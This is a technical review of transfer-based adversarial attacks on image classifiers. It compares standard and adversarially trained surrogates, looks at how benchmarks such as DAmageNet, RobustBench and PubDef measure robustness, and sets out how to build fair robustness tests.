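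| Attack | Seven standard victims | Adv. trained victim | Correct images lost, if clean error is 38.4% | The same, if it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 19.6% | 39.7% | 2% | 7% |
| Momentum | 34.3% | 40.6% | 4% | 9% |
| DI | 50.9% | 41.4% | 5% | 10% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 47.6% | 15% | 19% |
| GRA | 71.7% | 49.7% | 18% | 23% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 50.5% | 20% | 24% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 60.9% | 37% | 40% |

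*The first two columns of figures are error rates from Wang, Ge and colleagues, at 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The last two are estimates, and assume that no clean errors become right.*

The estimates for the older attacks are uncertain, but the one for OPS is much more reliable. OPS adds about 22 points to the clean error, for a total of 60.9, and its 21-point lead over I-FGSM is the same whatever the clean error is. MEF adds about nine points to the clean error.

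OPS also scores well above every other attack crafted on a standard surrogate. The next best, DeCoWA and a weight-tuning method called AWT, both reach 50.5%. DRA scores higher still, at 70.8%, but it fine-tunes its surrogate, so the surrogate is no longer a standard model. Among the other attacks, success against standard models does not reliably predict success against robust ones. For example, GRA, which averages gradients over points near the image, trails MEF by 15 points on the standard models but does at least as well on the robust one.

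Targeted attacks avoid the clean-error problem almost entirely, because a model rarely gives an unaltered image the specific wrong label the attacker chose. But they depend more on the surrogate, and they almost always fail against this victim. L2T, which learns combinations of image transformations, produces the chosen label on a standard Swin 84.3% of the time, but on the adversarially trained model only 0.2% of the time. Only one targeted attack in the review exceeds 0.3% on the adversarially trained model.

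The exception is OPS, at 45.2%, but that figure is better left unused. In the same table, OPS reaches its target on only 19.7% of images for a standard VGG-16 and 13.0% for a standard vision transformer. It would be strange for a defended model to be so much easier to push to a chosen label than an undefended one, and the OPS figures for the other defences are also anomalous. Perhaps the counts for the defended models included any wrong label, as in the untargeted tests.

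### Where the alterations miss

Zheng and colleagues studied the same question using standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. They tested every pairing of surrogate and victim and describe transfer between the standard and robust versions as "extremely low". Sharing an architecture did not improve transfer. For example, a standard ConvNeXt-B was more vulnerable to adversarial images made on a standard Swin-B than to those made on an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B.

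They explain this by the level of detail that each kind of model responds to. Any picture or alteration can be split into slow changes across the image (low frequencies) and fine texture (high frequencies), and they split each model's gradient with respect to its input in this way. The standard models respond fairly evenly across most of the range but ignore some frequencies, notably the very lowest. The adversarially trained models respond most strongly to the frequencies that the standard models ignore.

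A transferred attack follows the surrogate's gradient, so its perturbations contain the frequencies that the surrogate is sensitive to. If the surrogate is a standard model, much of the perturbation budget goes into detail that has little effect on a robust victim.

TI offers a way to check this. It replaces the gradient with a blurred version,

$$g_t = W * \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y),$$

where $W$ is a bell-shaped averaging window, 15 pixels wide in Djilani and colleagues' tests. Blurring strips out fine detail and keeps slow changes. Their version of TI also resizes the picture at random with the same settings as DI, so the blur should be the main difference between the two.

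On the standard ResNet-50 at 4/255, the blur cuts the success rate from 71.3% to 43.6%. On the adversarially trained one, it raises the rate from 2.2% to 2.8% at 4/255 and from 13.1% to 18.0% at 16/255, the highest of any attack in the set. The results for the mixed defence are consistent with this. At 16/255, mixing raises the success rate less for TI than for any other attack, from 6.84% against Swin-L alone to 7.52%, as one would expect if blurred alterations do less harm to the standard half.

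TI and Admix are among the three strongest attacks on Djilani and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 at 4/255, although both are weak in absolute terms. This ranking does not fit well with their claim that adversarial training fundamentally disrupts those two attacks in particular.

Robust models are still vulnerable to an attacker who can query them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, two random-search attacks that use only the victim model's predicted labels succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence, including adversarial training.

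### The studies side by side

| Study | Distortion limit | Victim | What the score counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues | 4/255 | ResNet-50, multi-step | Probably correct images lost | 1.0–2.9% |
| Djilani and colleagues | 4/255 | Swin-L, multi-step | Probably correct images lost | 0.2–1.1% |
| Djilani and colleagues | 16/255 | ResNet-50, multi-step | Probably correct images lost | 9.7–18.0% |
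| Djilani and colleagues | 16/255 | Swin-L, multi-step | Probably correct images lost | 2.5–6.8% |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | 16/255 | Single step, random start | All errors | 38.4–60.9% |
| Fang and colleagues | 16/255 | Four Inception models | Changed predictions | 46.2% |
| Chen, DAmageNet | RMSE of about 7 | Denoising ResNeXt, multi-step | All errors | 35.4% |
| Chen, DAmageNet | RMSE of about 7 | Five Inception models | All errors | 70.7–82.2% |

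*Untargeted attacks from standard surrogates. Ranges cover attacks, except in the last row, where they cover victims.*

The widest gap in the table, between about 1% and about 80%, is mostly due to differences between the victim models. Chen's two rows show this, since both use the same image files. The results for the Inception models, including those from Fang and colleagues, therefore don't contradict the low rates for multi-step models.

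Raising the budget to 16/255 closes some of the gap between Djilani and colleagues' 1% to 3% and the review's 40% and more, and removing the clean errors closes most of the rest. For the momentum attack, the order may even reverse, with 11% of correctly classified images lost in Djilani and colleagues' study and an estimated 4% to 9% in the review. The surrogates, images and victims all differ, and without the clean error of the review's victim, we can't tell whether this remaining difference is real.

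OPS challenges the claim in *RobustBlack* that the most advanced black-box attacks struggle even against simple adversarial training. In the review, it far outperforms all nine attacks behind that claim. But the review tested OPS at 16/255 on one fairly weak victim, and neither study tested it at 4/255 or on a model like Swin-L. On the robust ResNet-50, the older attacks' success rates at 4/255 were about a sixth of those at 16/255. A similar drop would reduce OPS's success rate from 37% to around 6%, still at least twice what any of the nine achieved.

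## What changes when the surrogate is adversarially trained

Nearly all the attacks in the previous section used standard surrogates, and most failed against models trained on multi-step adversarial images. But robust models are public too, so an attacker can download one and use it as the surrogate instead.

### Features that only some models use

A common explanation for the failures uses the distinction between robust and non-robust features, which comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019). *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) defines a feature as a function that turns an image into a number for how strongly some pattern appears in it. A feature is non-robust if a small change to the image can easily change that number. Non-robust features still help predict the labels of ordinary photographs, so standard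 models learn them alongside robust ones. A robust model should rely mainly on robust features.

Suppose a standard model adds two features, a coarse shape and a fine texture, and predicts "cat" when the total is above zero. A robust model uses only the shape. One picture has a shape value of 1 and a texture value of 0.5. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, an attacker can lower the texture by 4 or the shape by 0.4.

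An attack on the standard model lowers the texture, because that reduces the total fastest. The total falls from 1.5 to −2.5 and the standard model is wrong, but the robust model still answers "cat" because the shape is still 1. With the robust model as surrogate, the attacker lowers the shape to 0.6. The standard model's total is then 1.1, so both models still answer "cat". At 16/255, if every change can be four times as large, the shape falls to −0.6 and the total to −0.1, and both models are wrong. Real models don't separate shape and texture so neatly, but the measurements below follow much the same pattern.

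Gradients offer a way to test the idea on real networks. If an alteration $\delta$ has Euclidean length $r$ and points along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss $L_v$ changes by roughly

$$L_v(x+\delta) - L_v(x) \approx r\, \|\nabla L_v(x)\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With 150,528 colour values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore be well above chance, yet it would give the attacker only a twentieth of the rise available from the victim's own gradient.

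Djilani and colleagues measured this cosine on 1,000 ImageNet images. Robust victims' gradients aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the two robust models differed in architecture and size. This fits the previous section's finding that robust and standard models respond to different levels of detail. However, the approximation holds only for small changes, so it is less reliable at 16/255.

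### How robust the surrogate should be

Springer and colleagues compared surrogates with different amounts of robustness. They used ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained against perturbations within set Euclidean limits, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.1 allows a change of about 25 levels out of 255 to a single colour value, or of less than a tenth of a level to every value in the image. Springer and colleagues call networks trained at such small limits "slightly robust".

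They ran a targeted attack on 1,000 validation images, one from each class, and assigned each image a random wrong class as its target. The attack ran for 300 steps at 16/255 with momentum, random transformations and a blurred gradient. It succeeded if the victim model predicted the target class.

| Surrogate's training limit | Eight convolutional victims | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
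| None (standard) | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

*Targeted success at 16/255, from Springer and colleagues' figures for a loss that raises the target class's score. CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.*

On the convolutional victims, attack success peaks when the surrogate is trained with a perturbation limit near 0.1, then declines as the limit increases to 1 and beyond. The position of the peak depends on the attack's loss function, however. With ordinary cross-entropy, average success on these victims rises from 12.8% with the standard surrogate to 53.5% at a limit of 0.1 and 61.2% at 1.

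They also ran the attack on victims trained at a limit of 3. Images from the standard surrogate did not transfer to these, and success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

To find out why, they altered 990 pictures so that each produced almost the same response in the surrogate's second-to-last layer as one of ten unrelated pictures. They then checked whether the altered picture and the unrelated one also produced similar responses in the second-to-last layers of other networks. On a ResNet-50V2 victim, the average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.284 with the standard surrogate, 0.510 with a surrogate adversarially trained at 0.5, and 0.321 with one trained at 5. Other victims showed a similar rise and fall.

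Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every standard network they tested, while two standard networks may share surprisingly few. They suggest that many non-robust features don't affect a very robust surrogate's output, so an attack on that surrogate doesn't alter them. The rise and fall in transfer success as surrogate robustness increases supports this explanation, but all the surrogates were ResNet-50s, and the experiment doesn't identify which features the networks share.

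### The same attacks on two surrogates

Djilani and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for robust victims. They ran the same single-surrogate attacks at 4/255 on two WideResNet-101-2 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained. Because the architecture is the same, differences in the results should come mostly from training.

| Victim | Momentum | DI | TI | Ghost | LGV | UAP |
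|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.62 → 15.96 | 65.95 → 15.28 | 41.50 → 8.48 | 49.36 → 17.95 | 87.39 → 81.34 | 7.11 → 0.73 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 0.98 → 12.44 | 1.51 → 13.83 | 2.04 → 12.39 | 1.13 → 14.15 | 2.17 → 2.78 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.60 → 9.67 | 0.92 → 9.74 | 1.19 → 7.28 | 0.48 → 9.23 | 1.05 → 1.60 | 0.18 → 0.36 |
| Mixed defence | 2.00 → 7.59 | 2.79 → 7.07 | 2.08 → 5.09 | 1.70 → 6.69 | 2.57 → 4.90 | 0.63 → 0.37 |
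| Robust Swin-L | 0.51 → 8.94 | 0.88 → 8.72 | 1.22 → 6.78 | 0.53 → 8.16 | 1.10 → 1.57 | 0.18 → 0.31 |

*Success rates in per cent at 4/255, with the standard surrogate before each arrow and the robust surrogate after it.*

On average, the robust surrogate raised attack success by 6.42 percentage points against the four robust victims and lowered it by 35.19 points against the standard ResNet-50. Both averages cover eleven attacks, two of which (BASES and TREMBA) query the victim and used other surrogates. Without those two, the gain is still 6.4 points and the loss is 33.6.

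The loss is probably smaller for most other standard victims, since a ResNet-50 is an unusually easy target for a standard WideResNet.

The gain on robust victims is large in relative terms. The momentum attack's success rate on Swin-L rises more than seventeenfold, but the attack still fails on more than nine in ten images. AutoAttack, which has white-box access, succeeds on 25.98% of images, nearly three times as many.

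With the robust surrogate, the choice of attack also matters less. On Swin-L, momentum reaches 8.94% and variance tuning 8.95%, although variance tuning computes six times as many gradients. TI, which blurs the gradient, was the best attack on Swin-L with the standard surrogate, but with the robust one it trails momentum, DI and Ghost. If a robust model's gradient is already mostly coarse patterns, blurring has little left to remove and may only discard useful detail.

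The robust surrogate also changes how the victims rank. The mixed defence becomes harder to fool than Swin-L under momentum, DI, TI and Ghost. Its standard half seems to help here, although it is a weakness against standard surrogates.

Djilani and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial training closes weak spots that standard models share. An attack on a robust surrogate would then have to find weak spots that adversarial training leaves open, and other robust models may have the same ones. The gradient measurements are consistent with this hypothesis, but they don't locate any weak spots.

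### Why LGV and UAP gained so little

LGV barely benefits from the robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues suspected that LGV destroys the surrogate's robustness by retraining it before the attack. They tested ten of the retrained copies with AutoAttack, and all had a robust accuracy of 0%. Ten copies from Ghost, which does no retraining, averaged 51.54%.

That establishes what happened to the surrogate and makes their explanation for the small gain likely. LGV also still fools the standard ResNet-50 victim on 81.34% of images, as one would expect if its surrogate had become more or less a standard model again. A stricter test would add adversarial images to the retraining and see whether the gain returns.

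UAP stays below 1% on every robust victim with either surrogate. It has to find one pattern that works on all images, and at 4/255 such a pattern may hardly affect the robust surrogate itself, though nobody has tested that explanation here.

### When a robust surrogate helps against standard victims

Djilani and colleagues' results suggest that the surrogate should match the victim, but Li and colleagues' results complicate this rule. Their benchmark includes RFA, Springer and colleagues' method of crafting attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It also includes DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that attacks on it push images away from the distribution of ordinary photographs.

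| Victims and budget | I-FGSM: standard | I-FGSM: RFA | I-FGSM: DRA | Combined: standard | Combined: RFA | Combined: DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine standard, 8/255 | 87.79% | 47.49% | 48.55% | 35.70% | 43.00% | 51.10% |
| 15 new standard, 8/255 | 89.95% | 63.93% | 65.76% | 52.38% | 62.08% | 68.80% |
| Nine standard, 16/255 | 76.99% | 15.18% | 13.43% | 15.30% | 9.67% | 14.66% |
| Three robust, 8/255 | 95.57% | 91.83% | 91.35% | 94.17% | 86.37% | 88.32% |

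*Average victim accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 surrogates, where lower means a stronger attack. "Combined" is their stronger optimiser with several augmentations.*

With I-FGSM at 8/255, RFA cuts the accuracy of standard victims from 87.79% to 47.49%, the opposite of what Djilani and colleagues found. But I-FGSM on a standard surrogate is a weak baseline. With the combined attack, the ordinary ResNet-50 is the better surrogate, reducing accuracy to 35.70%, compared with 43.00% for RFA.

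The stronger optimiser lowers accuracy by 52 points with a standard surrogate but by only 4 with RFA's. With DRA's, it makes the attack slightly weaker. The augmentations and the robust surrogate probably address much the same problem, overfitting to quirks of one standard network, so an attacker gains little from using both.

The two studies agree on robust victims. RFA with the combined attack causes 13.6% errors, compared with 5.8% for the standard ResNet-50 surrogate. Some of these errors would probably occur without an attack, because the images were only known to be labeled correctly by ten *standard* models, and even the weakest attack leaves 2.8% errors. Subtracting 2.8 points from both results would leave 10.8 and 3.0. RFA also causes more errors than every standard surrogate in the test, including the transformers, which cause at most 8.0%.

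### Degree of robustness or size of the budget

The findings on standard victims may differ because RFA's surrogate was only slightly robust and Djilani and colleagues' was very robust. Djilani and colleagues describe the earlier work's models as mildly robust and their own as extremely robust. Their surrogate's Ghost copies still label about half the images correctly under AutoAttack, so its robustness is certainly substantial. Springer and colleagues' curve also predicts that attacks from a surrogate well past the peak should do badly on standard convolutional victims.

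The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues don't state the training limit of their RFA surrogate, and neither study varies the degree of robustness while holding everything else fixed.

Degree of robustness also can't explain a reversal within Li and colleagues' results. With the combined attack, RFA is 7.3 points behind the standard surrogate at 8/255 and 5.6 points ahead at 16/255. The two tests use the same surrogates, victims and optimiser, and differ only in budget. Li and colleagues describe the results at 16/255 as consistent with those at 8/255, which overlooks the reversal. At a Euclidean limit of 5, which permits less total change than 8/255, RFA is 14.7 points behind.

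The shape-and-texture example follows this pattern, since lowering the shape fools the standard model only at the larger budget. The pattern would also help explain why Springer and colleagues found robust surrogates so effective, since they worked at 16/255 with a fairly strong optimiser. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also used 16/255 when their adversarially trained Swin-B was such a good surrogate for standard victims. Djilani and colleagues' paired test used 4/255, the setting least favourable to a robust surrogate.

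Both factors probably matter, but the evidence for the budget is clearer. Someone could run the missing experiment by crafting images at 4, 8 and 16/255 on each of the ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues trained at max-norm budgets, then testing every set on the same victims.

DRA's highest error rate, the 70.8% that Wang, Ge and colleagues report on their adversarially trained victim, was also measured at a budget of 16/255. By the previous section's estimates of that victim's clean error, DRA makes it misclassify about 53% to 55% of the images it had labelled correctly, roughly 15 points more than OPS does. Li and colleagues' three robust victims had an error rate of only 11.7% under DRA with the combined attack, at half the budget. Those victims are also much more robust than the single-step model in the review, so the two results don't conflict.

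### Choosing surrogates for a fair test

A fair test of robust victims needs at least one strongly robust surrogate. Without one, Djilani and colleagues would have reported a success rate of about 0.5% for the momentum attack on Swin-L, although the same attack reaches 8.9% when crafted on a strongly robust public network. The test also needs standard surrogates, because some defences have standard parts, and slightly robust surrogates, because attacks crafted on them can transfer to a wide range of victims.

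Djilani and colleagues advise attackers to choose a surrogate according to how robust the victim seems. A zero-query attacker may know how robust the victim is from public documentation, but can't find out by sending it test images. Attacking a standard and a robust surrogate together might remove the need to choose. Springer and colleagues expected ensembles of slightly robust surrogates to do better than single ones, but did not test any ensembles.

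A benchmark's builder can publish a separate set of images for each surrogate and report each victim's worst result, so there is no need to guess which surrogate will be most effective. Averaging over surrogates can hide differences between victims. With momentum, the averages over Djilani and colleagues' two surrogates are 4.7% for Swin-L and 4.8% for the mixed defence, which makes the two victims look equally robust. Their worst results are 8.9% and 7.6%, both from the robust surrogate.

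Robust surrogates make it harder to keep victims held out, because many of the best robust models come from a few research groups. For BASES, Djilani and colleagues used a robust Swin-B surrogate that came from the same group as the Swin-L victim and was trained in much the same way. BASES then reached 12.55% on Swin-L, the highest rate on that victim. But BASES also queries the victim, so it is unclear how much of this rate came from the similarity between the two models. In a test of the mixed defence, a Swin-L surrogate would overlap even more with the victim, since one of the defence's two parts is a robust Swin-L.

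The builder should also measure each surrogate's robust accuracy just before crafting the adversarial examples, as Djilani and colleagues recommend after their experience with LGV. Otherwise, a set labelled "robust surrogate" might come from a network that has lost its robustness. The better surrogate can change with the budget, so the builder has to compare surrogates at each budget.

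## What a transfer error rate can and cannot show

Even with well-chosen surrogates, a benchmark tests a model on only a few altered versions of each picture. At a budget of 4/255, each colour value can be any of up to nine whole numbers, so a standard ImageNet picture has up to $9^{150{,}528}$ permitted versions. DAmageNet's limits permit even more, but it contains only one version of each picture.

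An error rate on a fixed set is therefore a lower bound on the damage that the worst attack could do. Write $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ for the permitted versions of picture $x_i$, and $x_i'$ for the version in the set:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i') \neq y_i] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{x \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y_i]$$

The right-hand side is the error under the worst possible attack, which equals one minus robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this error exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Every real attack, including AutoAttack, gives only a lower bound on the error, and certified methods give an upper bound that is often very pessimistic.

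A high error rate proves that a model is weak at the perturbation budget tested, but not at smaller budgets. Chen's ResNet-50 misclassifies 93.94% of DAmageNet, so its accuracy under the worst attack within DAmageNet's limits is at most 6.06%. Those limits allow each colour value to change by up to 25.5/255, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model is at 4/255.

A low error rate is much weaker evidence. The denoising ResNeXt misclassifies 35.40% of DAmageNet. Liu and colleagues measured 59.0% error on a closely related denoising network under AutoAttack at 4/255. Any image within 4/255 of the original also satisfies DAmageNet's limits, since its RMSE can't exceed 4. If the two networks are about equally robust, DAmageNet reveals at most 60% of the errors that an attacker could cause.

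### One model under different attackers

Djilani and colleagues ran many kinds of attack on the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255:

| What the attacker uses | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One standard surrogate | Momentum | 1.68% |
| One standard surrogate | LGV, the best of nine | 2.92% |
| Ten standard surrogates and the victim's answers | BASES | 2.83% |
| Four standard surrogates and the victim's answers | TREMBA | 3.56% |
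| The victim's labels, up to 1,000 queries | SignFlip | 4.29% |
| The victim's scores, up to 1,000 queries | Square | 16.05% |
| The victim's parameters | AutoAttack | 43.84% |

AutoAttack succeeds 15 times as often as the best zero-query attack. Its 43.84% success rate seems to be measured only on images that the model labels correctly before the attack. The model's clean accuracy is about 63%, and losing 43.84% of that leaves about 35%, which matches its robust accuracy of 34.96% on RobustBench.

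Square picks random squares in the image, shifts the colour values inside them as far as the budget allows, and keeps the changes that bring the victim closer to a mistake. Even this largely random search finds more than five times as many errors as LGV.

Part of the gap comes from using standard surrogates, and a better surrogate narrows it considerably but doesn't close it. Djilani and colleagues didn't test this ResNet-50 with a robust surrogate, but they did test a ResNet-18 that Salman and colleagues had trained in the same way. The best zero-query attack using a robust surrogate succeeded against that model 14.4% of the time, while AutoAttack succeeded 50.5% of the time.

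BASES and TREMBA both combine surrogate models with queries to the victim model. BASES (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*) attacks a weighted ensemble of surrogates and adjusts the weights based on the victim's outputs. TREMBA (Huang and Zhang, 2019, *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*) trains a generator on surrogates, then queries the victim to search the generator's small internal space for an input that produces a successful alteration.

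BASES and TREMBA have success rates of 81.08% and 89.56% against a standard ResNet-50, but against the robust one they do hardly better than LGV. More computation didn't help much. BASES reached 2.56% with four times as many steps on its surrogates, and TREMBA reached 5.24% with four times as many search steps. Both attacks can use queries only to select among alterations derived from the surrogates, and few alterations derived from standard surrogates work on a robust victim. Cai and colleagues themselves warn that BASES needs a diverse ensemble.

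TREMBA's queries help more when the perturbation budget is larger. At 16/255, TREMBA fools the robust ResNet-50 on 32.67% of images, compared with 18.0% for the best zero-query attack and 13.76% for BASES.

### Do the attacks rank models in the same order?

A low transfer rate could still be useful if it put models in the right order. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, and for Square their figures support this strikingly well. They print Square's results for seven of their robust models, and the order is exactly the same as under AutoAttack. (The agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because AutoAttack includes a version of Square and the best four models are within 0.4 points of each other.)

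Model rankings from transferred attacks agree less well with those from AutoAttack. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across all nine robust models at 4/255, the rank correlation between AutoAttack and the momentum attack is only 0.30. Most of the disagreement comes from the mixed defence, which is the hardest model to fool with AutoAttack and the easiest with the momentum attack. Without it, the correlation is 0.86.

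Even that 0.86 mostly reflects the difference between groups of models. Liu and colleagues' large models beat Salman and colleagues' ResNets under both attacks, but the order within each group changes. Salman's ResNet-18 is the weakest of the three ResNets under AutoAttack and the strongest under the momentum attack. A transfer test can probably separate a very robust family of models from a moderately robust one, but it shouldn't be used to choose between two models from the same family, or between a mixed defence and anything else.

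### When transfer beats a white-box attack

A transferred attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking, as happened with the single-step Inception models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) therefore recommends a transfer test for every new defence. It advises using a surrogate as similar to the victim as possible, such as the same network without its defence, and also trying a strong adversarially trained model and an ensemble.

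They also advise comparing attacks image by image, since averages can hide the problem. Suppose a white-box attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images and a transferred attack fools it on 100. The white-box attack succeeds more often, as expected. But if 60 of those 100 are images on which the white-box attack failed, the model's error rate is at least 46%, and evaluators should find out why the white-box attack missed them.

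RobustBench has automated a similar check. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of one model whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When they restarted Square 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

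Passing the check is weak evidence that a model's gradients are sound. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that its model kept 88% to 92% accuracy on transferred images, and treats such high accuracy as a sign that there is no masking. That inference depends heavily on the surrogate. Suppose the worst attack would succeed against a robust model 44% of the time, but masked gradients limit a white-box attack to 10%. Images transferred from a standard surrogate succeed 3% of the time. The model passes because the white-box attack succeeds more often than the transferred images, even though the white-box test has missed most of the model's errors.

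### What happens after a set is public

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* offers the images for both "robustness testing and adversarial training". A model trained on DAmageNet has seen the test images and their labels, so testing it on those images gives no meaningful result.

Crude cheating of this kind would be fairly easy to notice. DAmageNet consists of altered validation images, so the model's error on the unaltered ones would probably also be suspiciously low. Running the public attack code on ordinary training images and training on the results would be much harder to notice. The model would never have seen a test picture, but it would have learned to resist this one attack on this one surrogate. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence on the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness.

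It helps to keep the images secret, as the organisers of the 2017 competition did with their final 5,000. But Croce and colleagues note that a contest with a deadline can only identify the best defences of its time. RobustBench stays open and accepts new attacks from outside. If one of them lowers a model's robust accuracy below AutoAttack's figure, the leaderboard shows the lower number too. The builder of a fixed set could similarly add new images every year or two and report each model's worst result.

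Without such additions, a test set becomes outdated. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) argued that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory, but it counted ensemble adversarial training as real progress against black-box attacks. The three ensemble-trained Inception models did have low error rates on the attacks of the time, but two years later they misclassified between 71% and 81% of DAmageNet.

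DAmageNet is also dated. Its distortion limits are fixed, as is its only surrogate, VGG19, which dates from 2014. Mao and colleagues' ViT-Huge, without adversarial training, did about as well on it as the denoising ResNeXt, so a low error may only mean that a model has little in common with VGG19.

Carlini and colleagues make a more basic objection that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, because a serious attacker would adapt to it. They consider resistance to attacks that don't adapt "necessary but not sufficient", and a fixed set of images can test only that kind of resistance.

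### PubDef

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) take nearly the opposite view in *PubDef*, arguing that white-box attackers are unrealistic because a company can keep its model's parameters secret and can detect or limit repeated queries. But the company can't stop someone from downloading a public model, attacking it and submitting the result to the company's own model. Their threat model therefore lets the attacker use every public model for the task, but not train a new one or run a query attack.

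PubDef trains a network specifically against this attacker:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x_i'), y)\Big]$$

Each $x_i'$ is an adversarial version of the image, made by running PGD on a public model, and $\pi_i$ is its weight. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, these images don't depend on the network being trained, so the defender can make them all in advance. For ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues used three public models: one standard, one adversarially trained, and one trained to handle corrupted images.

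They then attacked the result with examples generated by 11 methods on each of 24 public models, 264 combinations in all, and reported accuracy under the most successful one.

| ResNet-50 | Unaltered images | Worst of 264 transferred attacks | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Adversarially trained (Salman and colleagues) | 63.0% | 36.2% | 57.6% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 32.3% |

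*Accuracy on ImageNet in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests. The abstract gives PubDef 62%, from a version with a slightly different training loss.*

PubDef withstands 264 transferred attacks reasonably well, but white-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. This is the clearest demonstration I know of that a low transfer error doesn't prove a model is robust.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest an explanation. Together, the 264 attacks can change a given picture in at most 264 independent directions, out of 150,528. The attacks may also overlap a good deal. If so, training on a few of them defends against most of the others, but not against the rest of the permitted changes.

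The comparison with the adversarially trained model is less fair than it looks, because the list of 24 public models includes a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues that appears to be the same model as the one in the table. If so, its worst "transferred" attack is really a white-box attack. The drop in accuracy from 63.0% to 36.2% supports this, since it means losing 42.5% of the correct images, almost the same as the 43.84% that Djilani and colleagues measured with AutoAttack. If the model instead lost 14.4% of its correct images, like the ResNet-18 attacked from a robust surrogate, its accuracy would be about 54%, and PubDef's lead would be about 9 points instead of 27. That estimate is rough, because a surrogate from the same family might do more damage.

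A company that deploys a downloaded model exposes itself to white-box attack. The 36.2% figure is a fair warning to such a company, but it is a poor measure of how well adversarial training resists transferred attacks.

PubDef was also tuned to its test to some extent. Its accuracy is 70.6% under the attacks it trained on and 63.0% under the worst of the others, so it has learned to resist more than those attacks. But Sitawarin and colleagues chose the three training surrogates partly by checking the network against attacks from every public model, and they replaced one surrogate as a result. They also tried several training losses, which gave accuracies from 57.3% to 63.0%, and reported the best. The supposedly unseen models therefore influenced the design, and attacks from a new surrogate might lower its accuracy further.

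PubDef is a sensible choice for someone who can keep the parameters secret and block query attacks, especially since it loses less than two points of accuracy on unaltered images. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge its limits, including that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate. Their results are much weaker evidence about robustness in general, because PubDef does far worse than the adversarially trained model under the Square attack.

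### The case for fixed sets

Testing a model on a fixed set of adversarial images takes little compute. All of DAmageNet takes 50,000 predictions, one per image. The Square attack makes up to 1,000 queries per image, so running it on RobustBench's 5,000 images can take five million predictions. With a fixed set, the tester also doesn't have to choose a step size or number of steps, so there are fewer ways to run a weak attack by mistake.

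The results are also easy to reproduce because everyone tests on the same files. A researcher can run a new model on them years later without rebuilding the old attack. Researchers still have to prepare the images the same way, but that is far easier to check than an attack's code and settings.

Fixed sets of images also work on models that gradient attacks can't handle. The kinds of model that RobustBench excludes can all still label the images, although a model that makes random choices needs several runs. A commercial service that returns only its answers can also be tested this way.

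For these models, a fixed set may be the only practical test, and a high error rate on it is conclusive within the set's limits. For a model with usable gradients, the set is a good first test. The tester can stop there if the error is high; otherwise, the next step is AutoAttack, followed by an attack designed for that defence.
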